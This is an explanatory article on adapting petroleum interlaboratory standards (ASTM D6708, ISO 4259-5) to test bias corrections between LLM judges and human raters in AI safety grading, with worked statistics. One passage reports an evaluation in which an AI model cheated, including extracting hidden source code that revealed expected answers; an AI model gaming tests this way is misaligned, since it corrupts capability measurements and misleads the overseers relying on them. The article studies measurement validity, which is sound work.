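# Testing a Bias Correction Between Two AI Evaluation Methods Across Laboratories

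## What does it mean for two evaluation methods to agree across laboratories?

Safety testers put prompts to an AI system, collect the outputs and grade them. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of unsafe outputs. Human raters or a second language model (an "LLM judge") can do the grading. The two often give different percentages for the same outputs, and organisations that grade in the same way can still get different percentages. A bias correction is a rule for converting one method's score into the other's by adding a fixed amount, multiplying by a factor, or both. Petroleum laboratories have a written procedure for deciding whether such a correction is worth making. It appears in ASTM D6708, *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* (2024), and ISO 4259-5, *Petroleum and related products* (2023).

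*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides an example of two evaluation methods giving different results. The paper compares ways of training a model to be safe, and all its harm rates come from one judge, GPT-4o-mini. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors graded 200 responses without seeing its labels. The judge had flagged 100 as unsafe. The humans found 13 unsafe responses that it had passed and cleared one that it had flagged, for a total of 112. The same batch was therefore 50% unsafe according to the judge and 56% unsafe according to the humans.

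Suppose two laboratories use those numbers. The first only wants to know which training method is safer, so the bias doesn't matter to it, because the judge is lenient towards all of them. The second must keep a system under a ceiling of 52% (an unrealistically high figure, used for illustration), and there the six points decide whether the system passes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, takes the first laboratory's view that a constant offset doesn't change the rankings, since one panel of judges scores every model. The bias can also run in the other direction, as in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which reports that LLM judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. That benchmark gives systems relative grades alongside its scores.

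The first laboratory is justified only if the six-point difference stays roughly the same from one model to the next, and there is reason to doubt that here. As the paper notes, a judge that misses harm understates it most for the model that produces the most, which compresses the gap between models. The six-point difference also depends partly on the sample, half of which was deliberately drawn from responses the judge had flagged. If the judge's labels stay as reliable as they were in this check, where 99 of 100 flags were right and 13 of 100 passes were wrong, a batch of 200 with only 20 flags would contain about 43 unsafe responses by the human count, or 22% against the judge's 10%. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, which is fair for the balanced batch but much less obvious for a batch where flags are rare.

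### The terms

An evaluation method is everything used to turn outputs into a score, including the rubric, the grader and the scoring rule. Two methods can therefore share a judge that marks harm from 1 to 5, if one counts marks of 3 and above as unsafe and gets 50%, while the other counts only marks of 4 and above and gets 41%. A laboratory is an organisation that applies a method independently of the others. Three institutes that run the same judge and get 47%, 50% and 53% count as three laboratories, but one institute that runs it three times counts as one. A response set is a fixed batch of outputs that both methods grade, like the 200 above, and corresponds to a "material" or "sample" of fuel in the petroleum standards. A result is the number that one laboratory obtains for one response set, such as 56% from 112 unsafe responses in 200.

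*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. Both institutes used the same scenarios, criteria and judge model. On the scenarios that Singapore contributed, one AI agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs at Singapore and 35.0% at Korea. Each institute built its own pipeline and generated its own runs, so the judge model scored different outputs at each institute, and grading alone does not explain the gap.

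Repeatability is the spread of results when one laboratory repeats one method on the same response set. For example, results of 49%, 50% and 51% have a standard deviation of 1 point. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) has a clean design for measuring it, in which the same judge grades identical inputs several times with the same prompt and settings. The spread in AI testing can be large. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), when a safety-scoring tool tested a safe model, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points out of 100. With nine runs the difference fell to 0.9 points, though a small difference is expected when the nine runs are drawn from the same ten. The paper calls this "reproducibility", but in interlaboratory testing the term for variation between one team's reruns is repeatability.

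Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories apply one method to the same response set. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) gives the definition from ISO 5725, the general series of standards on measurement accuracy:

σ²(reproducibility) = σ²(between laboratories) + σ²(repeatability)

With a repeatability of 1 point and a between-laboratory standard deviation of 2 points, the reproducibility variance is 4 + 1 = 5, which makes the standard deviation about 2.2 points. (Gauge R&R studies, common in manufacturing, use "reproducibility" for the between-laboratory part alone, so the same word can carry a smaller number.)

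Testers often state reproducibility as a limit, R. The difference between two single results from different laboratories exceeds R about 5% of the time. R is roughly 2.8 standard deviations, because a difference includes the error of both results and 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8. In the example, R is 6.3 points, so a six-point difference between two laboratories running the same judge on the same responses would not be surprising. A single comparison therefore could not distinguish a six-point gap between a judge and human raters from this variation. Detecting the gap requires averages over several laboratories.

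A constant bias is a fixed difference between two methods. For example, the judge might give 10%, 20% and 40% on three response sets where the humans give 16%, 26% and 46%. A proportional bias is a fixed ratio, so for the same judge results the humans might give 12%, 24% and 48%. With a set-specific bias, the difference varies from one response set to the next (+2 points, then +11, then −4), and no single correction removes it.

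None of these terms implies that the human raters are right, so a laboratory that treats their ratings as the truth is adding its own assumption. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) explains that bias in ISO 5725 means distance from an accepted reference value, whereas in D6708 it means only that two methods differ. ASTM designed the D6708 procedure to be symmetric, so that a laboratory gets an equivalent correction whichever method it adjusts.

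### Why a high correlation settles so little

Studies of LLM judges often report how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores. Here are the percentages of responses that a judge rated unsafe in five response sets, with two invented versions of what human raters might have found.

| Response set | Judge | Humans, version A | Humans, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
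| 3 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 75 |

Human scores are always 15 points higher than the judge's in version A and always 1.5 times as high in version B. The correlation between human and judge scores is exactly 1 in both versions.

The arithmetic explains why. To compute Pearson's r, one first subtracts each column's average, and that wipes out any constant. The judge's deviations are then −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Version A has the same deviations, and version B has 1.5 times as much. One then multiplies the deviations pair by pair, adds them up and divides by the spread of both columns, and that wipes out any factor:

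- Version A: 1,000 / √(1,000 × 1,000) = 1
- Version B: 1,500 / √(1,000 × 2,250) = 1

We can't identify the correction from the average difference either, since it is 15 points in both versions. Adding 15 to the judge's results removes all the error in version A but leaves errors of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 points in version B.

Clinical chemists know that two methods can correlate perfectly and still give different results. Simundic (2016), in *Statistical analysis in method comparison studies part one*, illustrates this with two sets of glucose readings, one exactly five times the other, and a correlation of 1.00. AI papers still treat correlation as agreement. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compares several judge models with one another. Of the three pairs it reports, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation, 0.895, but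 also the largest average difference in scores, 0.122. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but differed by only 0.004. The paper takes the correlations as a high level of agreement, which is true of the rankings but not of the scores.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, reports the absolute size of the deviations between judge and human scores alongside their correlation, because a uniformly strict judge can correlate well with humans while giving much lower scores.

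Two methods can also have a large average bias and a poor correlation, in which case correcting the bias achieves little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B's scores averaged 23.04 points above the human raters', with a correlation of 0.275, and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 9.54 points above, with a correlation of 0.340. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove almost all of the average bias but leave the scores just as poorly ordered.

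Those correlations concern individual items, however, and errors on individual items can cancel out over a batch. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that its reproducibility figures are an upper bound on agreement about individual conversations, because they come from averages over whole metrics. The petroleum procedure works with averages per sample. A laboratory that applied it to AI would learn about the percentage for a response set, but not whether a particular response got the right label.

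When graders give labels instead of scores, papers tend to report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) writes it as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa counts a missed unsafe response and a false alarm alike, so it doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. It also isn't measured in percentage points, and a laboratory can't use it as an additive or multiplicative correction.

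On GPT-4o-mini's 200 responses, observed agreement was 0.93 and chance agreement was 0.50, so kappa was 0.86. If the errors were swapped, so that the judge missed one unsafe response and raised 13 false alarms, the human count of unsafe responses would drop to 88. The judge's unsafe rate would then be six points too high instead of six too low, but kappa would still be 0.86. Kappa also depends on the balance of the labels. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports one case of 70% raw agreement with a kappa of 0.00 and attributes it to imbalanced classes.

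### Two meanings of "coverage"

Range coverage is whether the response sets used for calibration span the cases to which a laboratory will apply the correction. If 5% to 40% of the responses in those sets are unsafe, a model with 70% unsafe responses is outside the range. A tool-using agent is also outside it, whatever its unsafe rate, if every calibration set came from a chatbot. ASTM similarly cautions users against applying its limit to materials that differ significantly in composition from those in the study.

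Interval coverage is how often the intervals that a laboratory calls 95% intervals contain the true value. The actual rate can differ from the stated one, especially with few laboratories. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) simulated studies with three laboratories. Intervals for the repeatability variance contained the true value in 95.0% of simulations when built one way and in 67.8% when built another. The two meanings of coverage are easy to confuse, but a laboratory can have either without the other. For example, its intervals may contain the true value about as often as stated for chatbots but far less often for agents.

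### Where the procedure comes from

Fuel laboratories often have several accepted ways to measure one property. For example, ASTM lists two gas-chromatography methods for measuring benzene in finished gasoline. If a seller uses one and a buyer uses the other, they need to know whether a difference between their results comes from the fuel or the methods. ASTM intends D6708 to guide commercial agreements and decisions about what to do with a product.

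ASTM's petroleum committee first approved D6708 in 2001, and the current edition dates from March 2024. ISO published the first edition of ISO 4259-5 in December 2023 and a corrected version in March 2024. Both standards help laboratories assess how well two methods agree and decide whether a simple correction would improve their agreement. They then set a limit, called the between-methods reproducibility (R_XY), on the difference between a corrected result from one method and a result from the other, obtained by different operators. The difference should exceed this limit by chance only about 5% of the time.

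The procedure requires results from several laboratories on a common set of materials. It assumes that no correction is needed unless there is strong statistical evidence for one, and then it favors a simple correction over a complex one. ASTM advises users to decide first how small a bias would be of no practical concern, and it describes that choice as subjective and dependent on the application. The two laboratories at the beginning disagreed about this choice, which no test could have settled for them.

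Both standards cover only quantitative properties of petroleum and petroleum products, so no AI laboratory can claim to comply with them. Their arithmetic can still be applied to AI grading because it needs only averages and their standard errors, but their assumptions may not hold. Two fuel methods are meant to measure the same physical property, while an AI judge and a human panel may define "unsafe" differently. Percentages also can't exceed 100, yet applying a correction factor of 1.5 to a judge's result of 80% predicts that humans will find 120% of the responses unsafe.

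Searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026, one for D6708 and one for interlaboratory AI evaluation, turned up no AI study that uses D6708 or ISO 4259-5. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a company or institute may have reported such a study elsewhere.

The most closely related paper found was *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares LLM and human grades of how relevant documents are to a search query. It uses Bland–Altman plots, a tool from medical measurement that shows the average difference between two methods and the range in which most individual differences fall. These plots can reveal a bias but don't determine how to correct it. The paper found a larger and more variable bias where queries and documents clustered densely by meaning than where they were sparse. If safety grading behaves the same way, some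 of the difference between judges and humans will depend on the set of items being graded, and no single constant or factor will remove it.

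## What must laboratories collect before a correction can be tested?

D6708 is for two methods that are supposed to measure the same property. Its calculations can't show whether they do, so the laboratories have to check this before they collect any data. In 2026, two evaluations each gave a single AI model very different scores, and a biased grader caused neither difference.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating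 attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these numbers robust. The 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

The ratio between one model's horizons under two scoring rules can't be used to correct the next model's horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratio is 270 to 11.3, or about 24, which mostly reflects how often that model cheated and on which tasks. A model that never cheats has the same horizon under all three rules, so its ratio is 1. Choosing one rule and rescoring the stored runs resolves the difference exactly and doesn't require a second laboratory.

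The other case comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small games whose rules and goals the AI has to work out by playing. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Here are the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

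| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Adding a constant would not correct these differences, and neither would multiplying by one, since the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 5.6. ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its own provider built for it. The harness also changes what the model does, not how it is graded, so there is no difference between graders to correct.

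TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison without that caveat. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much the harness affected Sol's scores.

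In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate these problems from grading bias. They study attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed in making a model misbehave. They distinguish the success criteria, which define misbehaviour, from the judge, which applies those criteria imperfectly. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and both rates are valid measurements of those quantities. In their medical analogy, nobody would compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, even in a large study.

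If two methods share their criteria and differ only in who or what applies them, D6708's corrections are worth testing. If the criteria differ, fitting a correction first can give badly wrong results. Suppose one laboratory makes a single attempt with each harmful prompt, while another makes ten and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt works. A model that complies 10% of the time on every prompt scores 10% at the first laboratory and 65% at the second. A model that always complies with one prompt in ten and never with the others scores 10% at both. No correction can turn 10% into 65% for one model and leave it at 10% for the other.

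In safety grading, differences in definition can be harder to separate from bias. For example, a rubric may not mention responses that open with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions, and the human raters may fail them while the judge passes them. That disagreement is probably partly a matter of definition and partly a matter of bias. A reasonable test is whether someone can write the difference down as a rule. If so, both methods should adopt the rule before the study starts, and any remaining disagreement is a candidate for correction.

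### Response sets and laboratories

D6708 requires at least ten materials that both methods measure and at least six laboratories for each method. The materials must span the methods' "intersecting scopes", the range where both methods are valid. If a judge handles English and Spanish, and the human raters read English and French, all the response sets must be in English. The laboratories that run the judge don't have to be the ones that run the human panels. The final draft of ISO's standard called for ten laboratories per method.

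The rest of the design comes from a companion standard, D6300. The 2017 edition, ASTM (2017), recommends at least eight laboratories, so that the final figures are still based on six if some results are unusable. Each laboratory tests every sample twice, and the study needs at least 30 of these pairs of results. Without a pilot study, the number of laboratories times the number of samples must also be at least 42. Six laboratories with ten response sets as samples would produce 60 pairs, which meets both requirements.

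Every laboratory has to grade the same outputs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Determination of Precision and Bias Data* (2024) refers to "identical test items" in its current definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. For AI grading, these items are frozen transcripts, which the organiser generates once and sends to every laboratory. An agent's transcript should include the tool calls and their results as well as the final answer.

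Each laboratory could instead generate its own responses, as the Singapore and Korea institutes did in their joint test. But if a model gives unsafe responses 20% of the time, the true unsafe percentage will vary between batches of 200 independent responses with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. That is more than the 2.2 points of reproducibility in the earlier example, and all of it would appear as grading error in the study. If both methods grade the same frozen transcripts, this variation doesn't affect the comparison.

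However, ASTM warns that if a study fixes conditions that laboratories don't normally fix, its precision figures will be better than most users can achieve. If the written method sets the judge's temperature (a setting for how random its output is), every laboratory should use that value; if it doesn't, the organiser shouldn't set one either. The human raters should likewise be competent people who would normally do the work, not the specialists who wrote the rubric.

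Each laboratory reports one figure per response set, the percentage of responses judged unsafe. The sets should differ in this percentage, the model that produced them, the type of harm and the language. If recent models all produce sets with 1% to 3% unsafe responses, the organiser will have to add sets from older or deliberately weakened models. These features should also vary independently of one another. If every set with a high unsafe rate is in Hindi and every set with a low one is in English, a judge that is lenient in Hindi will look like a judge with a proportional bias.

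A single extreme set can also dominate the result. Where precision changes with the level of the property, ASTM limits each sample's leverage, a measure of how far it sits from the others:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of samples and x is the natural logarithm of the sample's planned level. Each sample's leverage has to be below 0.5. Seven response sets with planned unsafe rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% pass, since the highest leverage, at the two ends, is 0.46. Nine sets at 3% and one at 60% fail, because the set at 60% has a leverage of 1. Fuel chemists can use this formula unchanged, but an AI laboratory can't use it for a set with no unsafe responses, because zero has no logarithm.

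### Blind grading and independent panels

Under ASTM's rules, one person runs the study and takes no part in the testing. Each laboratory tests the samples in its own random order and may practise only on other samples. Knowing a sample's first result must not influence the second. If an operator can't ignore the first result, the laboratory must hide that the sample is a repeat.

An LLM judge can meet this condition if each grading starts in a new session. The laboratory also has to make sure the software isn't returning a stored answer, which would make the repeatability look perfect. Human raters are harder to blind because they may recognise a transcript, but the organiser can mix the repeats into a later batch and remove the name of the model. If one laboratory runs both methods, its human raters shouldn't see the judge's labels. The 2008 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical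 Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* similarly suggests double-blind testing in random order for that situation.

AI studies are most likely to miss the requirement for six laboratories on the human side. A typical validation compares a judge with one group of raters. However carefully that group works, its results can't show how much another group's would have differed, so they can't be used to estimate the reproducibility of the human method. The judge also needs several independent set-ups, and laboratories that use the same judge model may share its errors.

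Doing this properly takes a lot of work. If six panels each grade ten sets of 200 transcripts twice, that comes to 24,000 human gradings, even if only one person on each panel reads each transcript. At two minutes per grading, the total is 800 hours.

Every laboratory should also grade every set. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* reports how much five laboratories differed when they measured an enzyme in fluid from rats' lungs. For untreated rats, one laboratory reported values between 422 and 691 units per litre, while another reported between 36 and 66. On a logarithmic scale, the variance between laboratories was about 11 times the repeatability variance, and most of it came from different baselines rather than different sensitivity to the dose. The analysis could separate these two sources because all five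 laboratories tested the same doses with the same number of rats.

An incomplete design, in which some laboratories grade only some of the response sets, would mix differences between laboratories into the comparison of methods. Suppose one of six laboratories gives unsafe rates 12 points higher than the rest but grades only half the sets. The average for those sets rises by 2 points, which looks like a bias specific to those sets even though the laboratory caused it.

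### Set means and standard errors

For each response set, every laboratory first averages its own results. The set mean is the average of those laboratory averages:

Xᵢ = (1/L) × Σⱼ X̄ᵢⱼ

L is the number of laboratories with results for set i, and X̄ᵢⱼ is the average at laboratory j. If one laboratory runs a judge once and gets 44%, and another runs it three times and gets 50%, 51% and 52%, the set mean is the average of 44 and 51, or 47.5%. Pooling all four results would give 49.25%, because the second laboratory would have three times the weight of the first. The mean for the human method, Yᵢ, is calculated the same way. D6708 uses results without mathematical transformation, after outliers are removed under D6300.

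The standard error shows how uncertain the set mean is:

sᵢ = √{ [s_R² − s_r² × (1 − m)] / L }

Here s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation, s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, and m is the average of 1/n across laboratories, where n is the number of results a laboratory has for the set. The formula follows from the definition of reproducibility. Averaging n results from one laboratory divides the repeatability variance by n but leaves the between-laboratory variance unchanged, and averaging over L laboratories divides both by L.

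In the earlier example, s_r was 1 point and s_R² was 5. With six laboratories running once each, the standard error is √(5/6), or 0.91 points. Two runs each reduce it to √(4.5/6), or 0.87, and a hundred runs each reduce it only to 0.82. Twelve laboratories with one run each reduce it to 0.65. Finding more laboratories therefore helps much more here than rerunning a judge, even though reruns are cheap.

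### Two tests before any correction

Both standards require two checks on the data before anyone chooses a correction. The first is whether each method can tell the response sets apart. For the judge, D6708 defines the total sum of squares as

TSS_X = Σ [(Xᵢ − X̄) / sᵢ]²

where X̄ is an average that gives more weight to sets with smaller standard errors. A laboratory divides TSS_X by S − 1, where S is the number of sets, and compares the answer with the 95th percentile of the F distribution, which describes how large a ratio of two variances becomes by chance. It then does the same for the human method. If either method fails, the procedure stops.

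Suppose there are ten response sets, each with a standard error of 0.87 points, and the reproducibility estimate has 30 degrees of freedom, the minimum in D6300. The threshold for F is then 2.21. If the judge's means are 9% for two sets, 10% for six and 11% for two, F is about 0.6 and the judge fails. If the means run from 5% to 50% in steps of five points, F is about 306 and the judge passes.

The noisier the human panels, the more the set means must vary. If the reproducibility standard deviation for human ratings is 8 points, and each of six panels grades every set once, the standard error of each set mean is 3.3 points. The set means then need a standard deviation of almost 5 points to pass. The sets from well-behaved models, with 1% to 3% unsafe responses, would vary far too little.

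The second check is whether the methods correlate well enough for one to predict the other. In the 2024 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement*, laboratories calculate a correlation r between the two columns of set means, with each set weighted by 1/(s_Xi² + s_Yi²). They then compute

F = (S − 2) r² / (1 − r²)

and compare it with the 99th percentile of the F distribution with 1 and S − 2 degrees of freedom. If F falls short, ASTM considers the methods too discordant for any correction to help. With ten response sets the threshold is 11.26, so r has to be at least 0.76. With 20 sets, 0.56 is enough.

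Passing is therefore weak evidence that the two methods agree. It rules out unrelated methods, but even a perfect correlation doesn't identify the correction, as the invented human scores in the previous section showed. Because the formula squares r, a correlation of −0.9 passes as easily as one of 0.9. A laboratory should also check the sign of r, since a judge whose unsafe rates fall as the humans' rise has probably had its labels reversed.

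The 2008 edition used a different test. Laboratories first fitted the best line between the methods and calculated CSS₂, the weighted sum of squares left over. They then computed

F = [(TSS_X + TSS_Y − CSS₂) / S] / [CSS₂ / (S − 2)]

and compared it with the 95th percentile. This version adds the variation in the two methods together, so a method with very spread-out scores can carry one whose scores barely move.

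ARC Prize's table shows how the 2008 and 2024 tests differ, if its six effort levels are treated as response sets with equal standard errors. (They are six settings of one model, and D6708 needs ten materials.) The correlation between the harnesses is 0.51. Under the 2024 test, F is 1.4 against a threshold of 21.2, so the pair fails. Under the 2008 test, F is about 256 against a threshold of 6.2, so the pair passes. It passes because almost all of the combined variation is in the Standard scores, and a nearly flat line leaves little of that variation unexplained. But the line would predict roughly 98% for the Provider Adapter whatever the Standard score. The first check might have caught this, but only if the standard errors were above about 0.65 points. An AI laboratory that borrows the procedure should use the 2024 test.

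### Using proficiency-test data

The 2024 edition also accepts data from proficiency tests, in which many laboratories receive the same sample and compare their results. Each laboratory supplies one result per sample for each method. The data must still cover at least ten different materials across the intersecting scopes, none with too much leverage, and include at least ten results per method for each sample. Laboratories must also check that the results for each sample look roughly normally distributed, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, which can't exceed 1.12.

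Single results can't reveal repeatability, so the standard error comes from the method's published reproducibility limit:

s = R_pub / (2.8 × √N)

For a published limit (R_pub) of 6.3 points and 16 results, that is 0.56 points. Because the participants may be less consistent than the published limit implies, ASTM also requires a check on their results. For at least 80% of the samples, the standard deviation must not be significantly greater than R_pub/2.8, which is 2.25 points in this example. A sample with ten results passes if its standard deviation is below about 3.3 points.

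This would suit AI institutes that already routinely grade shared transcripts, since they wouldn't need to grade anything twice. But someone must first publish a reproducibility figure, which takes a full study of the kind described above. The figure also applies only to the exact method studied. ASTM doesn't allow significant changes to a test method after its precision statement is written, so a new version of the judge model or a rewritten prompt could make the figure obsolete.

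The 2024 edition allows studies that don't meet all these requirements to use the calculations for what it calls investigative applications, under the guidance of people who know the statistics and how the laboratories produced the data. A first comparison of an LLM judge with two or three human panels would be one such application. It could suggest whether a larger study is worthwhile, but it wouldn't meet the standard's conditions for a published correction.

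## How does the procedure choose between no correction, a constant, a factor and a line?

Once two evaluation methods have passed the checks on spread and correlation, each response set has two averages, one from the judge (X) and one from the human raters (Y), each with a standard error. D6708 then compares four ways of predicting Y from X. A laboratory can use X unchanged (class 0), add a constant (class 1a), multiply by a factor (class 1b), or do both, which gives a straight line (class 2). ISO 4259-5 has the same four classes.

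The comparison favours no correction unless the evidence against it is strong, and then it favours a constant or a factor over a line. Without this rule, the procedure would always choose the line. A constant correction is a line with a slope of 1 and a factor is a line through zero, so the best line fits the calibration data at least as well as either, even when its extra term only fits noise. The 2024 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* warns that models chosen without this restraint usually "do not perform well in practice".

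There is some evidence for this from LLM judges. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can learn a curved one. Both learned from pairs of judge and human scores. With 100 pairs, the linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the network did. With 1,500, the network did better on every metric. The linear correction had stopped improving well before that, because part of the judge's bias followed an S-shaped curve, which a straight line can't fit.

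A D6708 study may have only ten points to fit, so I expect the case for a simple correction to be at least as strong there, although each point is an average over many gradings. But the procedure never considers a curve, even when a laboratory has enough data to fit one.

### Fitting the four corrections

The following constructed data show the percentage of responses graded unsafe in ten response sets. Every average has a standard error of 2 points.

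| Response set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (X) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Humans (Y) | 11 | 12 | 22 | 29 | 29 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 60 | 61 |

The correlation is 0.99 and both methods separate the sets easily, so the data pass the preliminary checks.

D6708 measures how well each correction works by its CSS, the weighted sum of squared differences that remain after the correction. For class 0, each set has the same weight as in the correlation check:

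wᵢ = 1 / (s_Yi² + s_Xi²)

The difference between two averages contains the errors of both, so its variance is the sum of the two variances. Dividing by that variance gives more weight to the sets that the laboratories measured precisely. In the example every weight is 1/(4 + 4), or 1/8. The sum for class 0 is

CSS₀ = Σ wᵢ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)²

The humans' results are higher than the judge's by 6, 2, 7, 9, 4, 12, 10, 9, 15 and 11 points. The squares of these differences add up to 857, so CSS₀ is 107.1. If the methods differed only by random error, CSS₀ would be near 10, because each set would contribute about 1 on average.

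For class 1a, the constant is the weighted average difference:

a = Σ wᵢ (Yᵢ − Xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

CSS₁ₐ = Σ wᵢ [Yᵢ − (Xᵢ + a)]²

Here a is 8.5 points and CSS₁ₐ is 16.8, so a single constant removes more than four-fifths of the disagreement. But the remaining differences follow a pattern. Adding 8.5 points gives results above the human scores on four of the five lowest-scoring sets and below them on all five of the highest-scoring sets.

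A factor is harder to fit because it also multiplies the judge's errors. If a laboratory multiplies X by b, the variance of the difference becomes s_Y² + b²s_X², so the weights are

wᵢ = 1 / (s_Yi² + b² s_Xi²)

The weights now depend on b, and the best b depends on the weights. The laboratory starts with b = 1, calculates the weights, and then calculates three sums:

A = Σ wᵢ² XᵢYᵢ s_Xi²

B = Σ wᵢ² (Xᵢ² s_Yi² − Yᵢ² s_Xi²)

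C = −Σ wᵢ² XᵢYᵢ s_Yi²

The new value of b is

b = [−B + √(B² − 4AC)] / 2A

The procedure then recalculates the weights with the new b and repeats until b changes by no more than 0.1%. The result for class 1b is CSS₁b = Σ wᵢ (Yᵢ − bXᵢ)².

The formula for b is the ordinary solution of a quadratic equation. One obtains the equation by asking which b makes the CSS as small as possible, counting the effect of b on the weights as well as on the differences. With equal standard errors the weights cancel, and only three totals from the table matter: ΣX² is 9,625, ΣY² is 15,942 and ΣXY is 12,355. Then

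b = [6,317 + √(6,317² + 4 × 12,355²)] / (2 × 12,355) = 1.288

where 6,317 is the difference between the first two totals. CSS₁b is 7.79, less than half of what the constant left.

The line in class 2 uses the same three sums, but with each set's deviation from the weighted averages (xᵢ = Xᵢ − X̄ and yᵢ = Yᵢ − Ȳ) in place of Xᵢ and Yᵢ. The laboratory has to recalculate X̄ and Ȳ in every round, because the weights change. When b settles,

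a = Ȳ − bX̄

CSS₂ = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − bxᵢ)²

For the ten sets, b is 1.205, a is 2.87 and CSS₂ is 6.14.

| Class | Predicted human result | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no correction | X | 107.1 |
| 1a, constant | X + 8.5 | 16.8 |
| 1b, factor | 1.288X | 7.79 |
| 2, line | 2.87 + 1.205X | 6.14 |

The formulas for classes 0, 1a and 1b are those of the 2024 edition. The sums for the line come from the 2021 edition, which fits a factor in the same way. Earlier editions used a different algorithm. In the 2008 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* and in ASTM's *D6708-15* (2015), each new value of the factor is

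b = Σ wᵢXᵢYᵢ / [Σ wᵢXᵢ² − Σ wᵢ² s_Xi² (Yᵢ − b′Xᵢ)²]

where b′ is the previous value. This comes from the same minimisation, so both algorithms should reach the same answer. On the constructed data the older formula gives 1.343, then 1.289, then 1.288, while the newer one gives 1.288 at once.

ASTM revised the algorithm because in very rare cases, mostly with poorly correlated methods, the older one didn't converge to the best fit. Laboratories may keep using the older one if they check that CSS₁b never exceeds CSS₀ and that CSS₂ never exceeds CSS₁ₐ or CSS₁b. A violation means the fit has failed, because a factor of 1 is the same as no correction (class 0), and a line can reproduce any constant or factor correction. In that case, the newer algorithm's result applies.

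### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong slope

A spreadsheet's regression function assumes that only one of the two methods has appreciable error, which isn't true here. *Line-fitting by distance* (2003) explains that regressing Y on X treats the X values as fixed points with little or no error and minimises the vertical distances to the line. Regressing X on Y does the reverse, so neither version is right when the judge and the human panel both have errors.

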